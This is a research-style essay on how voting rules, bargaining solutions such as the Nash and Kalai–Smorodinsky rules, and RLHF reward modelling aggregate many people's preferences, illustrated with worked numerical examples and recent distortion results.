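When Eavey and Miller gave one committee member sole power to make proposals, the outcomes favoured that person, but by less than theory predicts. The proposers left the other members significantly better off than they needed to in order to win the vote, probably in part because the committees could talk and haggle. An optimizer pursuing its own target would make similarly generous proposals only if its designers had built it to do so.

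### Restraints on a majority

One remedy is to rule out "covered" options. Option A is covered if some option B beats A and every option that beats B also beats A. The remaining options form the uncovered set. Grofman and Godfrey (2014) report in *Aspiration Models of Committee Decision Making* that 90% of all outcomes fell inside this set in a reanalysis of nearly a dozen committee experiments. Palfrey is less impressed because the set is often so large that it predicts little.

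Feld, Grofman and Miller, in *Limits on Agenda Control*, give a reason to expect moderate outcomes when the options are points in a space. They draw every line that has no more than half of the voters' favourite points on either side, then find the smallest circle that touches all these lines. The smaller the circle, the less power an agenda-setter has, and votes lead towards the centre much more easily than away from it.

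But a division of resources has no such centre. Among A, B and C, the equal split covers the wasteful outcome of 2, 0 and 1. It does not cover 97, 1 and 2, because that division beats 60, 0 and 40, which beats the equal split. No other division covers 97, 1 and 2 either, so restricting the choice to the uncovered set would prevent waste but not extreme inequality. Ali and colleagues show that adding transfers to any decision makes it manipulable, so a setter could manipulate even a well-behaved spatial choice by attaching payments to it.

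Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority. The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff proved in 1988 that a 64% requirement guarantees an unbeatable option if preferences depend on distance and people's favourites are spread around a single centre without separate clusters. When the favourites are spread evenly through a convex region with n dimensions, the share of people who prefer any given rival to the average favourite is at most

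1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ

which is 50% on a line, 56% on a plane and never more than about 63.2%. This works because the people who prefer the rival all lie on one side of a straight boundary, and any straight cut through the average point leaves a substantial share of the region on both sides.

Three equal camps at the corners of a triangle break the condition, because any two of them hold 67% of the votes and can always find a point they both prefer. Dividing resources is worse, since 99 people out of 100 can always gain by taking something from the hundredth. In decisions with transfers, Ali and colleagues find that the setter gets their preferred outcome under any voting rule that gives nobody a veto. Giving everyone a veto would prevent this, but it would also let one person block any improvement. A 64% requirement also ignores how much each person gains or loses, so a proposal would still pass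 if 64 people each gained one point and the other 36 each lost a thousand.

According to Bottom, Eavey and colleagues in *The Institutional Effect on Majority Rule Instability*, requiring majorities in two separate chambers also makes an unbeatable option more likely to exist. The requirement helps a minority only if it controls one of the chambers.

Another way to resolve a cycle is to choose by lottery. A maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras proposed in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in the 1980s, gives each option a probability such that no alternative would, on average, win more votes than the option the lottery picks. By a result in game theory, one exists for any finite list of options. In Condorcet's three-way cycle, it gives each option a probability of one third. In the division among A, B and C, one maximal lottery makes each person's share equally likely to be anything from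 0 to 66⅔ units, with the three shares always adding up to 100. A person offered 20 units under a rival plan has a 20/66⅔, or 30%, chance of preferring it to the lottery's result. The rival plan can offer at most 100 units in total, so on average it wins at most 100/66⅔, or 1.5, of the three votes.

A maximal lottery takes away the setter's control over the order of votes. Each person gets 33⅓ units on average, the same as under the Nash rule, though any single draw can leave somebody with almost nothing. But when one option beats every other, the lottery selects it with certainty, so the proposal that leaves each of 49 people a thousand points worse off would still pass if the only alternative were the status quo.

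Rights that no vote can override address that problem directly. If everyone had a right to at least 20 units, no sequence of proposals could leave A, B or C with less, and D could take at most 40. A ban on imposing losses above a hundred points would block the proposal that harms the 49. Somebody still has to set these limits, and limiting welfare losses requires measuring them, which brings back part of the problem of comparing people. A strong optimizer might also find ways to harm people that no list of rights anticipated.

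Rights can conflict with unanimous preferences too, as Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on combining preferences, retells his example of two people and a controversial book. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd's first choice is for Prude to read it, his second is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it. If each has the right to decide whether he reads the book, Prude can choose not to read it and Lewd can choose to read it. Respecting both rights means Lewd reads the book, although both would rather Prude did.

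## Bargaining and the outcome if no agreement is reached

Bargaining theory assumes that each party can refuse a deal and so bring about the disagreement point, the outcome if no agreement is reached. A deal therefore has to leave everyone at least as well off as they would be without one. Usually many deals do, and the theory studies which of these people would choose, or ought to.

### Why the Nash rule multiplies gains

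Nash derived the product of gains from conditions on a fair bargain. Later writers usually list four:

- Efficiency: no other feasible outcome is better for everyone.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- Scale independence: measuring one person's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the bargain.
- Contraction independence: removing options that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the bargain, as long as the disagreement point stays the same.

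Economists often call the last condition independence of irrelevant alternatives, though in social choice theory that name usually refers to a different condition.

In the hundred-unit example, where each unit is worth 10 points to A and 1 to B or C, the first three conditions are enough to determine the outcome if everyone would have zero without an agreement. Dividing A's utility by 10 makes each unit worth one point to everybody, so the three positions are interchangeable. By symmetry and efficiency, each person gets a third of the units. On the original scale, that gives A about 333 points and B and C about 33 each.

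Nash needed contraction independence for feasible sets that rescaling can't make symmetrical, which is most of them. With two people, we can choose units so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible outcome then has a sum above 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that outcome and (1, 1) otherwise would have a product above 1. The set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetrical set whose edge is the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. In the larger set, symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is also in the original set, contraction independence selects it there too.

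Nash meant his bargaining rule as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree to. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that a bargaining rule can also be used as a recommendation, as an arbitrator would use it. An AI acting for other people needs a recommendation, and some features of the Nash rule are less attractive for that purpose. In one of Kıbrıs's examples, the European Union and a country that wants to join it negotiate the country's tariff on European goods, which can range from 0 to 100%. If both sides' utilities change in proportion to the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 50%. If the country becomes more cautious about gambles, so that its utility is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 33%. Caution may well weaken a real negotiator, but it seems a poor reason for an AI to give someone less.

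### Giving everyone the same share of their best outcome

In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) proposed a rule that keeps efficiency, symmetry and scale independence but replaces contraction independence with monotonicity. Monotonicity means that a person should not end up with less when new options appear that don't improve the best outcome anyone else could get.

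The Nash rule violates this condition. Suppose two people would each get zero without an agreement and can choose (100, 0), (0, 100), (75, 75) or any lottery over these. The Nash rule selects (75, 75). If (100, 70) becomes available, the rule selects it instead because the product of their gains rises from 5,625 to 7,000. The second person loses 5 points, even though a lottery could now give that person 77.5 while the first still gets 75.

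The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives everyone the same share of their best possible gain, and makes that share as large as it can. If bᵢ is the most that person i could get without anyone falling below the disagreement point, then

(uᵢ − dᵢ) / (bᵢ − dᵢ)

is the same for everyone. Here each person's best is 100, and the new option raises both people from 75 to 77. In the hundred-unit example, everyone gets a third of their best possible outcome, as under the Nash rule.

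But Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution can change when someone's best possible outcome does, even if nobody would choose the option responsible. The section before last compared options X (8, 4), Y (5, 9), P (10, 0) and Q (0, 10). With a disagreement point of zero and no lotteries, the solution is Y, because the smallest share of their best possible outcome that anyone gets is 50% under Y and 40% under X. Suppose an optimizer then discovers an option worth 1,000 to the first person and nothing to the second. The first person's share falls to 0.8% under X and 0.5% under Y, so the solution switches to X and the second person drops from 9 points to 4. The Nash rule still selects Y, since the new option's product is zero. If lotteries were possible, both rules would select a nearly even gamble between Y and the new option.

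Adding an option that one person would love reduces that person's weight under range scaling but strengthens their claim on everything else under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

In 1977 Ehud Kalai also studied a rule that equalizes the gains themselves, which amounts to maximin measured from the disagreement point. Under this rule, nobody ever loses because more options become available. That would be a valuable guarantee when an AI keeps discovering them, but the rule depends on comparing one person's gains with another's. None of the three has every advantage:

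| Rule | Independent of each person's units | Unaffected by removing unchosen options | New options never make anyone worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Yes | No | Only if nobody else's best outcome improves |
| Equal gains | No | Yes | Yes |

### How much depends on the disagreement point

All three rules measure gains from the disagreement point, so changing it can change the result as much as changing the rule. When the Nash rule divides the hundred units, it first gives each person enough units to reach their disagreement utility and then splits the rest equally. From (10, 10, 10), it sets aside 1 unit for A and 10 each for B and C. The remaining 79 units give everyone 26⅓ more. If nobody can receive fewer than zero units, the results are:

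| Disagreement point (A, B, C) | Nash outcome (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 333, 33, 33 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 273, 36, 36 |
| 500, 0, 0 | 667, 17, 17 |
| −100, −100, −100 | 933, 3, 3 |
| −1,000, −1,000, −1,000 | 1,000, 0, 0 |

The last row is the utilitarian outcome. Setting the disagreement utility to zero for A and just under 43 for B and C also produces the maximin outcome, in which each gets 48 points.

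In an ordinary negotiation, the disagreement point is partly a matter of fact. A union and an employer can estimate what a strike would cost them. But if an AI makes decisions for everyone, its designers also decide what it does when people fail to agree.

The fallback might be the present situation, which protects what people already have but also preserves existing inequalities, at least at first. A fixed starting point matters less as the feasible set grows. From (10, 10, 10), A gets 27% of 100 units but 33% of 10,000, which is almost the same share as when everyone starts from zero. If A is instead entitled to half of whatever there is, A's advantage doesn't shrink as the total grows.

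An equal split gives everyone the same claim regardless of what they have now. In the hundred-unit example, it leaves nothing to bargain over, since any other division makes somebody worse off. An equal split is harder to define for things people can't divide, such as shared laws, but a lottery can handle those. In *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008), a randomly chosen party selects the outcome if two people fail to agree, subject to a reasonable restriction. Without some restriction, a cruel party could make the disagreement point very bad for the other.

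Open conflict is more realistic in one respect, because people who expect to win a fight have little reason to accept less than it would bring them. József Sákovics and colleagues base their bargaining solution on how the parties would resolve a direct conflict, so the disagreement point changes with what is feasible. But a conflict involving very powerful AI could be terrible for everyone, as in the last two rows of the table. Suppose that every person would fall to −K, where K is very large compared with anything they could gain from a deal. Then

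log(uᵢ + K) ≈ log K + uᵢ/K

so maximizing the product of gains becomes nearly the same as maximizing the sum of utilities. The Nash rule no longer protects people who convert resources poorly. If some people would fall further than others, each person's weight is one divided by the distance they would fall, so those with the most to lose count least.

The present situation and an equal split seem easier to defend than conflict as the outcome if no agreement is reached, because neither weakens a person's claim when someone discovers a new way to hurt them.

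### Threats

In his 1950 paper, Nash assumed that neither person could affect the other's welfare without their consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to include threats. Each party first chooses what it will do if there is no deal. Those choices determine the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the Nash rule. A party therefore picks its threat for its effect on the final deal, even if carrying out the threat would harm the party itself.

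*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives the example of two hot-dog vendors. Each can go to the beach, which has 200 customers, or the airport, which has 80. The first vendor earns $3 per customer and the second $1, and they split the customers equally if they go to the same place. Acting separately, both choose the beach and earn $300 and $100. They would earn the most in total, $680, if the first went to the beach and the second to the airport.

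Suppose they can pay each other. If T is the largest total and d₁ and d₂ are what they would earn under their threats, an equal division of the surplus gives the first vendor

d₁ + (T − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (T + d₁ − d₂)/2

and the second (T + d₂ − d₁)/2. The best threat for both is to go to the beach, as they would have done anyway, so they end up with $440 and $240.

If the second vendor could also destroy $200 of the first vendor's business at a cost of $20 to itself, this threat would change the disagreement point to $100 and $80, and the deal to $350 and $330. The second vendor would gain $90 without carrying out the threat. In general, a threat that would cost the other party h and the threatener c gains the threatener (h − c)/2, so a party benefits from threatening anything that would hurt the other party more than itself.

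The hundred-unit example works the same way. If A could take 50 points from each of B and C, the disagreement point would be (0, −50, −50), and the Nash outcome would be 667, 17 and 17, as if A already owned half the units. If A could take 100 points from each, A would get everything.

When more than two people bargain, groups can make threats too. *Cooperative networks and Hodge-Shapley value* (2022) describes how Elon Kohlberg and Abraham Neyman extended Nash's model to any number of parties. In their version, a person's payoff depends on the threat power of the groups that person could join.

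Kalai and Kalai justify their solution partly by the condition that having an extra option never reduces what a party gets. They consider it natural for an arbiter to reward people, or at least not punish them, for revealing more options. This makes sense when the option is a new recipe, but much less when it is a way to sabotage someone. An AI that followed the rule would give people a reason to invent ever worse ways of harming one another.

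One way to rule out such threats is to count only what each party would do for its own benefit if talks failed. The second vendor wouldn't pay $20 to spoil the other's business, so the disagreement point would go back to $300 and $100. But some conflicts have several stable outcomes, and this test doesn't determine which one to use. Threats from anyone who would enjoy causing harm would also still count, so people could benefit from acquiring a taste for it or pretending to have one.

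Another option is to fix a disagreement point that no threat can change, such as equal shares. This works if the AI can prevent people from harming one another outside the bargain. Otherwise, they can still demand concessions by threatening such harm.

*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers such threats a serious danger in a future where people with different values bargain. Suppose Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her resources, and whether or not he agrees, he will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. If bad outcomes matter more than good ones, even a small number of carried-out threats could destroy most of the future's value. Forethought also doubts that everyone would accept a legal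 system that reliably prevented threats, or that such a system would be stable. The essay doesn't estimate how likely people are to carry out threats, and Forethought acknowledges that it hasn't studied the issue in depth.

### Those who gain least, and those who count

Under the Nash rule, doubling one person's gain counts as much as doubling anyone else's, whether it goes from 0.001 points to 0.002 or from 500 to 1,000. If an AI could raise one person's gain a millionfold from almost nothing, the rule would allow it to halve the gains of 19 other people to do so. The rule therefore gives strong priority to whoever gains least, though not unlimited priority as maximin does.

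If one person is already as well off as they could ever be, the product of everyone's gains is zero for every deal, so the bargaining rule can't rank the deals. Multiplying only the gains of people who can gain would solve this problem. But someone who prefers the disagreement point to every alternative can still block every deal. If the disagreement point is the present, a population of eight billion would almost certainly include such people. A worse disagreement point would give fewer people a reason to object, but it would also move the rule closer to a plain sum.

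The result also depends on who counts as a party. Suppose two countries with 1 million and 99 million people divide resources, starting from nothing, and everyone converts resources into utility at the same rate. If the parties are the countries, each gets half, so the smaller country gets 99 times as much per person. If the parties are individuals, everyone gets the same amount. An AI system that could copy itself might increase its share if each copy counted as a new party.

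Weights can prevent this. The weighted Nash rule maximizes

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × … × (uₙ − dₙ)^pₙ

where the weights add up to 1. If a party splits into two identical copies that share its weight, nothing changes, because x^a × x^b = x^(a+b). Kıbrıs notes that the weighted rules satisfy all of Nash's conditions except symmetry. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and anyone who isn't a party, such as an animal or a future person, benefits only if one of the parties cares about them.

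### Bargaining between moral views

The parties to a bargain can be moral theories as well as people. Nick Bostrom and others have suggested that someone who is unsure which moral theory is right could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, make this precise with the weighted Nash rule, where each theory's weight is the probability that the person assigns to it. An AI could apply the same formula to the moral views of the people it acts for. The main alternative is a weighted sum, which requires a common scale for the theories.

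The Nash rule avoids the need for a scale but requires a disagreement point, and here there is no fact about what would happen without an agreement. One candidate is the worst outcome for each theory. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grant-maker called Abdullah receives four proposals. One theory counts the welfare of all sentient animals and the other only that of humans:

| Proposal | All animals | Humans only |
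|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms many rats | −50 | 0 |

Including the migraine research can change the Nash rule's choice, although it should make no difference because both theories rank it below cash transfers. Suppose the theories have equal weight and the disagreement point combines each theory's worst outcome among all four proposals, giving (−50, 0). The rule then selects cash transfers, with a product of 600 (before taking the square root), compared with 585 for the disease project. Without the migraine research, the disagreement point is (10, 0) and the rule selects the disease project. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt recommend excluding any option that is worse than some alternative according to every theory before taking the worst outcomes. They note that the same restriction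 can protect a weighted sum whose scale depends on the options.

Bargaining also offers some protection against fanaticism, in which a theory with very little probability determines a decision because the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine someone who is almost sure that insects can't suffer but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are about 10¹⁹ of them. Suppose two theories disagree about which of two options is better, and the disagreement point is as bad for each theory as its worse option. The Nash rule then selects a lottery in which the option favored by a theory with a 1% weight has a 1% chance of being chosen, however high the stakes are according to that theory.

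This protection fails if the disagreement point is bad enough for the more probable theory. Suppose that failing to agree would be no worse for the 1% theory than losing the decision, but more than 100 times as bad for the 99% theory as giving in. The Nash rule then selects the 1% theory's preferred option with certainty. Threats would therefore be as dangerous between moral views as between people.

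Another objection is that the Nash rule depends only on expected utilities, so in the hundred-unit example it rates drawing lots for all 100 units as highly as giving each person a third. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split a donation between two causes would be just as happy to toss a coin for the whole sum. If they want to split it because extra money does less and less good, a weighted sum can also favour a split. For an AI deciding the whole future, the difference between a division and a lottery could be enormous.

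The Nash rule can also give different answers depending on whether it handles decisions separately or together. Jenny gives equal weight to a utilitarian theory and a common-sense one. She must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. The utilitarian theory cares far more about the donation, and the common-sense theory far more about the killing:

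| Choices | Utilitarian | Common sense |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Suppose the theories bargain over each decision separately, and each again gets its worse option if they don't agree. Under the Nash rule, Jenny then tosses a coin both times, and the expected value is 0 by either theory. If they bargain over both decisions at once, each concedes the issue it cares less about, and both get 9. Bargaining over everything at once would be best, but Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it completely impractical. A weighted sum gives the same result whether decisions are taken separately or together, as long as the issues are independent and its scale stays fixed. A very capable AI could consider many more decisions together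 than a person can, though it would still have to decide which ones to include.

In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the best version of the weighted sum was better than bargaining. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they say that which is better is an open question.

*Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) explores a version in which each theory starts out owning a share of a person's resources in proportion to its probability, and the theories then bargain over how to use them. Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* discusses a similar case, in which a donor's two moral theories disagree only about which charity to support. One plausible answer is to give 60% of the money to one cause and the rest to the other. For an AI acting for many people, the equivalent would be to give everyone an equal share of resources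 and let them trade. If someone enforced the shares, this would provide a clear disagreement point that doesn't reward the ability to harm others. It would not resolve a decision like Jenny's about whether to kill, because there is nothing to divide.

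## What experiments with AI systems show about the choice of rule

Developers who train chat assistants on human feedback rarely choose explicitly between adding up preferences, bargaining and voting. But they still apply a rule when they fit one reward model to many people's comparisons, and researchers have worked out roughly which one.

### The voting rule inside a reward model

A reward model gives each answer x a score r(x). Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers x to y is

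1 / (1 + e^(−(r(x) − r(y))))

They then pick the scores that make people's actual choices most likely. With these scores, each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it competes with, equals its actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank answers by how often they win.

Ranking options by average win rate amounts to a Borda count, in which an option earns a point on each ballot for every option ranked below it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell pointed out in 2023 that this applies to training from human feedback. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournaments.

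Suppose 55 of 100 people rank answer X over Y over Z, and the other 45 rank Y over Z over X. Z is a slightly clumsy paraphrase of Y.

| Answer | Wins against X | Wins against Y | Wins against Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Y | 45% | | 100% | 72.5% |
| Z | 45% | 0% | | 22.5% |

Y gets the highest score, although a majority prefers X to both of the others. Without Z in the data, X would have come first. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody then has to define how similar two answers are.

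Small changes to the procedure can change the voting rule. Many developers replace the votes on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before they fit the reward model. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head contests they win, so X comes first again.

The Borda result also assumes unlimited data and a separate score for every answer. Real reward models calculate scores from an answer's features, so that they can score answers nobody has rated. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the score is a weighted sum of features, standard training methods can rank an answer below one that everyone likes less. A single set of weights has to fit all the comparisons, and the weights that fit best overall may reverse a preference that everyone shares. A trained system may therefore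 lack the main property that reasonable aggregation rules have in common, which is respect for unanimous preferences.

### How a looser penalty changes the rule

The reward model ranks answers, and training determines how strongly the language model favors the higher-ranked ones. Developers usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(t·r), where r is its score and t is larger when the penalty is weaker.

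Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often, and 60% of people prefer the first. Their scores then differ by log 1.5, and the trained model gives the first answer with odds of 1.5^t to 1:

| t | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

At t = 1, the model behaves as if it picked a person at random and followed that person's choice. At t = 20, it almost always follows the majority. The votes and the reward model are the same in every row, so the shift from a lottery to majority rule is due only to stronger optimization. Researchers call this loss of variety "preference collapse". Halpern and colleagues warn that strong optimization can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

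### What one comparison per person leaves out

Suppose one answer gives everyone 2 points of utility, and another gives half of the people 3 and the other half 1. The sums are equal, but the Nash rule (with utility measured from zero) and maximin both favour the first answer. If each person compares the two answers once, the votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent and chose at random.

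According to Halpern and colleagues' survey, two groups of researchers have shown that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Developers therefore can't use such data to apply an egalitarian rule, however much they collect. With two comparisons per person and mild assumptions, they can work out how preferences are distributed in the population and optimize any welfare function.

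A second comparison from each person helps. For example, if people judge the same pair twice, those who choose at random give matching answers about half the time, while those with strong preferences nearly always do. Asking people to pick the best of three answers, or recording how long they take to decide, can also provide some of the missing information. But pooling the comparisons to fit a reward model discards the record of which ones came from the same person.

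### How much average utility training can lose

Pooled comparisons don't fully determine the sum of utilities either. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much that can cost. In their model, everyone has a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer, and people can differ in any way. Someone with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

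where β measures how reliably choices follow utility. If one answer is worth 1 to a person and another is worth 0, the person chooses the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99.3% of the time at β = 5.

Distortion here is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy. Gölz and colleagues look for the population that makes this ratio largest, given unlimited comparisons. If developers limit how far the trained policy may depart from the original model, it is compared with the best policy within the same limit.

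The experiments compare three methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, uses a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model, and is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose answers win at least half the time against those of any other allowed policy, without using scores. This policy is a maximal lottery if there is no limit on how far it can depart from the starting model. The method's name refers to Nash's work on equilibrium in games, not to his bargaining rule.

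The bounds depend on the quantity

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on departure | Distortion with a limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at most D², and at least about β when β is large | grows at least exponentially with β |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| Best possible with one comparison per person | D | D |

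An example shows why no method can do better than D. Suppose β is 10 and 4.8% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and nothing from the others. Everyone else gets nothing from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel out, so the votes split evenly between any two answers. The special answer has five times the average utility of any other, but the votes don't distinguish it from the rest. If β were infinite, so that people always chose the answer they liked better, distortion could be unlimited, which is the familiar weakness of majority rule.

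The proof for Nash learning is short. The curve that turns differences in utility into probabilities is steepest at zero, where its slope is β/4. Its average slope between 0 and 1 is smaller; call it s. For each person, the probability of preferring answer x to answer y is at most

½ + (β/4)·u(x) − s·u(y)

The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, so β/4 times its average utility across everyone must be at least s times the best policy's average utility. The best policy's average utility is therefore at most β/(4s) times the Nash policy's, and β/(4s) equals D.

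RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the trained model can move from the original. Again let β be 10. Almost everyone gets a utility of 0.1 from answer A, 0 from B and 1 from C, while one person in 5,000 gets 1 from B and 0 from the others. Nearly all the comparisons involve C, but the original model practically never gives C, and the limit prevents the trained model from giving it much more often, so the choice is effectively between A and B. Both lose almost every comparison with C, but B wins slightly more often because its few supporters almost always choose it over C. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and training favours B, although A's average utility is 500 times higher.

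Limiting how far a model can depart from the original is a common way to restrain optimization, but in this example it makes the outcome worse because it rules out the one answer that the reward model judged correctly. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad the distortion can be when the compared answers come from the original model. Haghtalab has since co-written a follow-up subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner* (2026), which suggests a more favorable view of the standard method.

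The result for Nash learning is more encouraging about strong optimization, because D doesn't depend on the number of answers or on how far the policy may depart from the original model. A wider search can increase the amount of utility lost, because the best answer improves, but it doesn't increase the largest share of the best answer's utility that Nash learning can lose. This guarantee covers only average utility and assumes that each person's utility from any answer is between 0 and 1.

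*Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2026) studies people who always report their true rankings, for whom D would be infinite. It assumes instead that each person's utility is a weighted sum of d features, with weights that add up to 1. Distortion then grows in proportion to √d under the best method that uses lotteries, and at least as fast as d² under methods that don't. The number of options again makes no difference. For a strong optimizer, this would mean that new options raise the worst-case loss only if they differ from the old ones in new features that people care about.

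### Different rules on the same data

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares rules using real people's choices about which patient should get a kidney, who should receive donated food, which of two chatbot answers is better, and whom a driverless car should spare. The researchers used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each feature of the options, then calculated how a model aligned by each rule would choose. They measured each person's welfare relative to a random choice between the options, so a negative number means that the person would be better off with a coin toss.

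A random dictatorship, which follows a randomly chosen participant on each question, achieves less total welfare than the utilitarian rule:

| Choices about | Average majority margin (percentage points) | Welfare lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney patients | 66 | 15.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 52 | 31.0% |
| Driverless cars | 41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people disagree more. In theory, it could be almost total if a few people cared intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposed, but none of the four datasets had that pattern. These figures are also relevant to standard training, because Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that RLHF has the same effect on welfare as a random dictatorship if people choose consistently, each person supplies the same share of the comparisons on every question, and the trained model faces the same questions. This result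 matches the first row of the earlier table, where t = 1.

The chatbot data cover 2,387 people. Whether the rule is utilitarian, RLHF or random dictatorship, some of them would be better off with a coin toss. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare prevents this, but it lowers average welfare, and a higher minimum lowers it more. Most of that loss comes from accommodating a few people. Raising the minimum as far as possible would give the maximin rule, but the researchers analyze this case only in theory.

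Their totals implicitly give more weight to people who choose more consistently, because consistent choices produce larger estimated utilities. Someone who cares deeply but finds the questions confusing would count for less than someone who has a mild preference but answers consistently.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, test training that aims to serve every group. One of their datasets contains 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The groups overlap and depend on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home, with everyone together as a sixth group. In the other dataset, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 characters and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Each method learned from one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion for the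 worst-served group, measured against the best single policy for that group alone:

| Method | Coffees | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| Nash learning for the whole population | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| The researchers' method, for the whole population | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| The researchers' method, for each group | 1.08 | 1.07 |

A figure of 1.28 means the group could have had 28% more utility. When the options were coffees, both kinds of training for the whole population raised average welfare but lowered the welfare of several groups, so the worst-served group did better with a random coffee. When the options were answers, training for the whole population helped even the worst-served group, probably because two of the six answers were false and few characters liked them. Rules for combining preferences conflict less when some options are bad for nearly everybody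 than when people differ only in taste.

The groupwise method does well partly because it can give different people different coffees. In 2024, Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which instead applies maximin to groups, each with its own reward model. Brodkey and colleagues argue that protecting only the group with the worst result is a weaker guarantee than theirs, which compares each group's result with the best that group could have had.

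### A few policies for many rules

A developer who is unsure how much inequality aversion to build in could prepare several policies. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) studies small portfolios of policies in which at least one policy is nearly optimal for each welfare function in a family. These functions, called "p-means", are the equally distributed equivalents defined earlier, with p = 1 − α.

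A few policies can be enough, as in the division of 100 units among A, B and C. For every α, either the utilitarian or the Nash division achieves at least 70% of the highest possible equivalent, and adding the maximin division raises this minimum to 77%. The three divisions are still very different for A, B and C. A portfolio gives people fewer outcomes to consider, but they still have to pick one.

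### Whether the gap grows with optimization

None of these experiments measures how far apart the utilitarian, Nash and maximin optima move as optimization gets stronger. Wojtowicz and colleagues come closest. When they made choices more deterministic in the chatbot data, the gap between the best-off and worst-off people widened under the utilitarian rule, RLHF and random dictatorship. This gap is between people under the same rule, though, and the options didn't change. Brodkey and colleagues varied how far the trained policy could depart from its starting point, but they compared training for groups with training for the whole population rather than comparing welfare functions.

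Researchers could test directly how far the rules diverge by using best-of-n selection, in which a model writes n answers and a reward model picks one. They could fit a reward model to each group, put the scores on a common scale, and select the best answer by sum, by product and by minimum. As n rose from ten to a hundred thousand, they could record how each rule's choice scored under the other rules. If each choice kept a steady share of the best possible score, the rules would diverge only mildly, as in the earlier examples with light-tailed utilities. If the share fell towards zero, the third premise of the argument would hold, at least for text.

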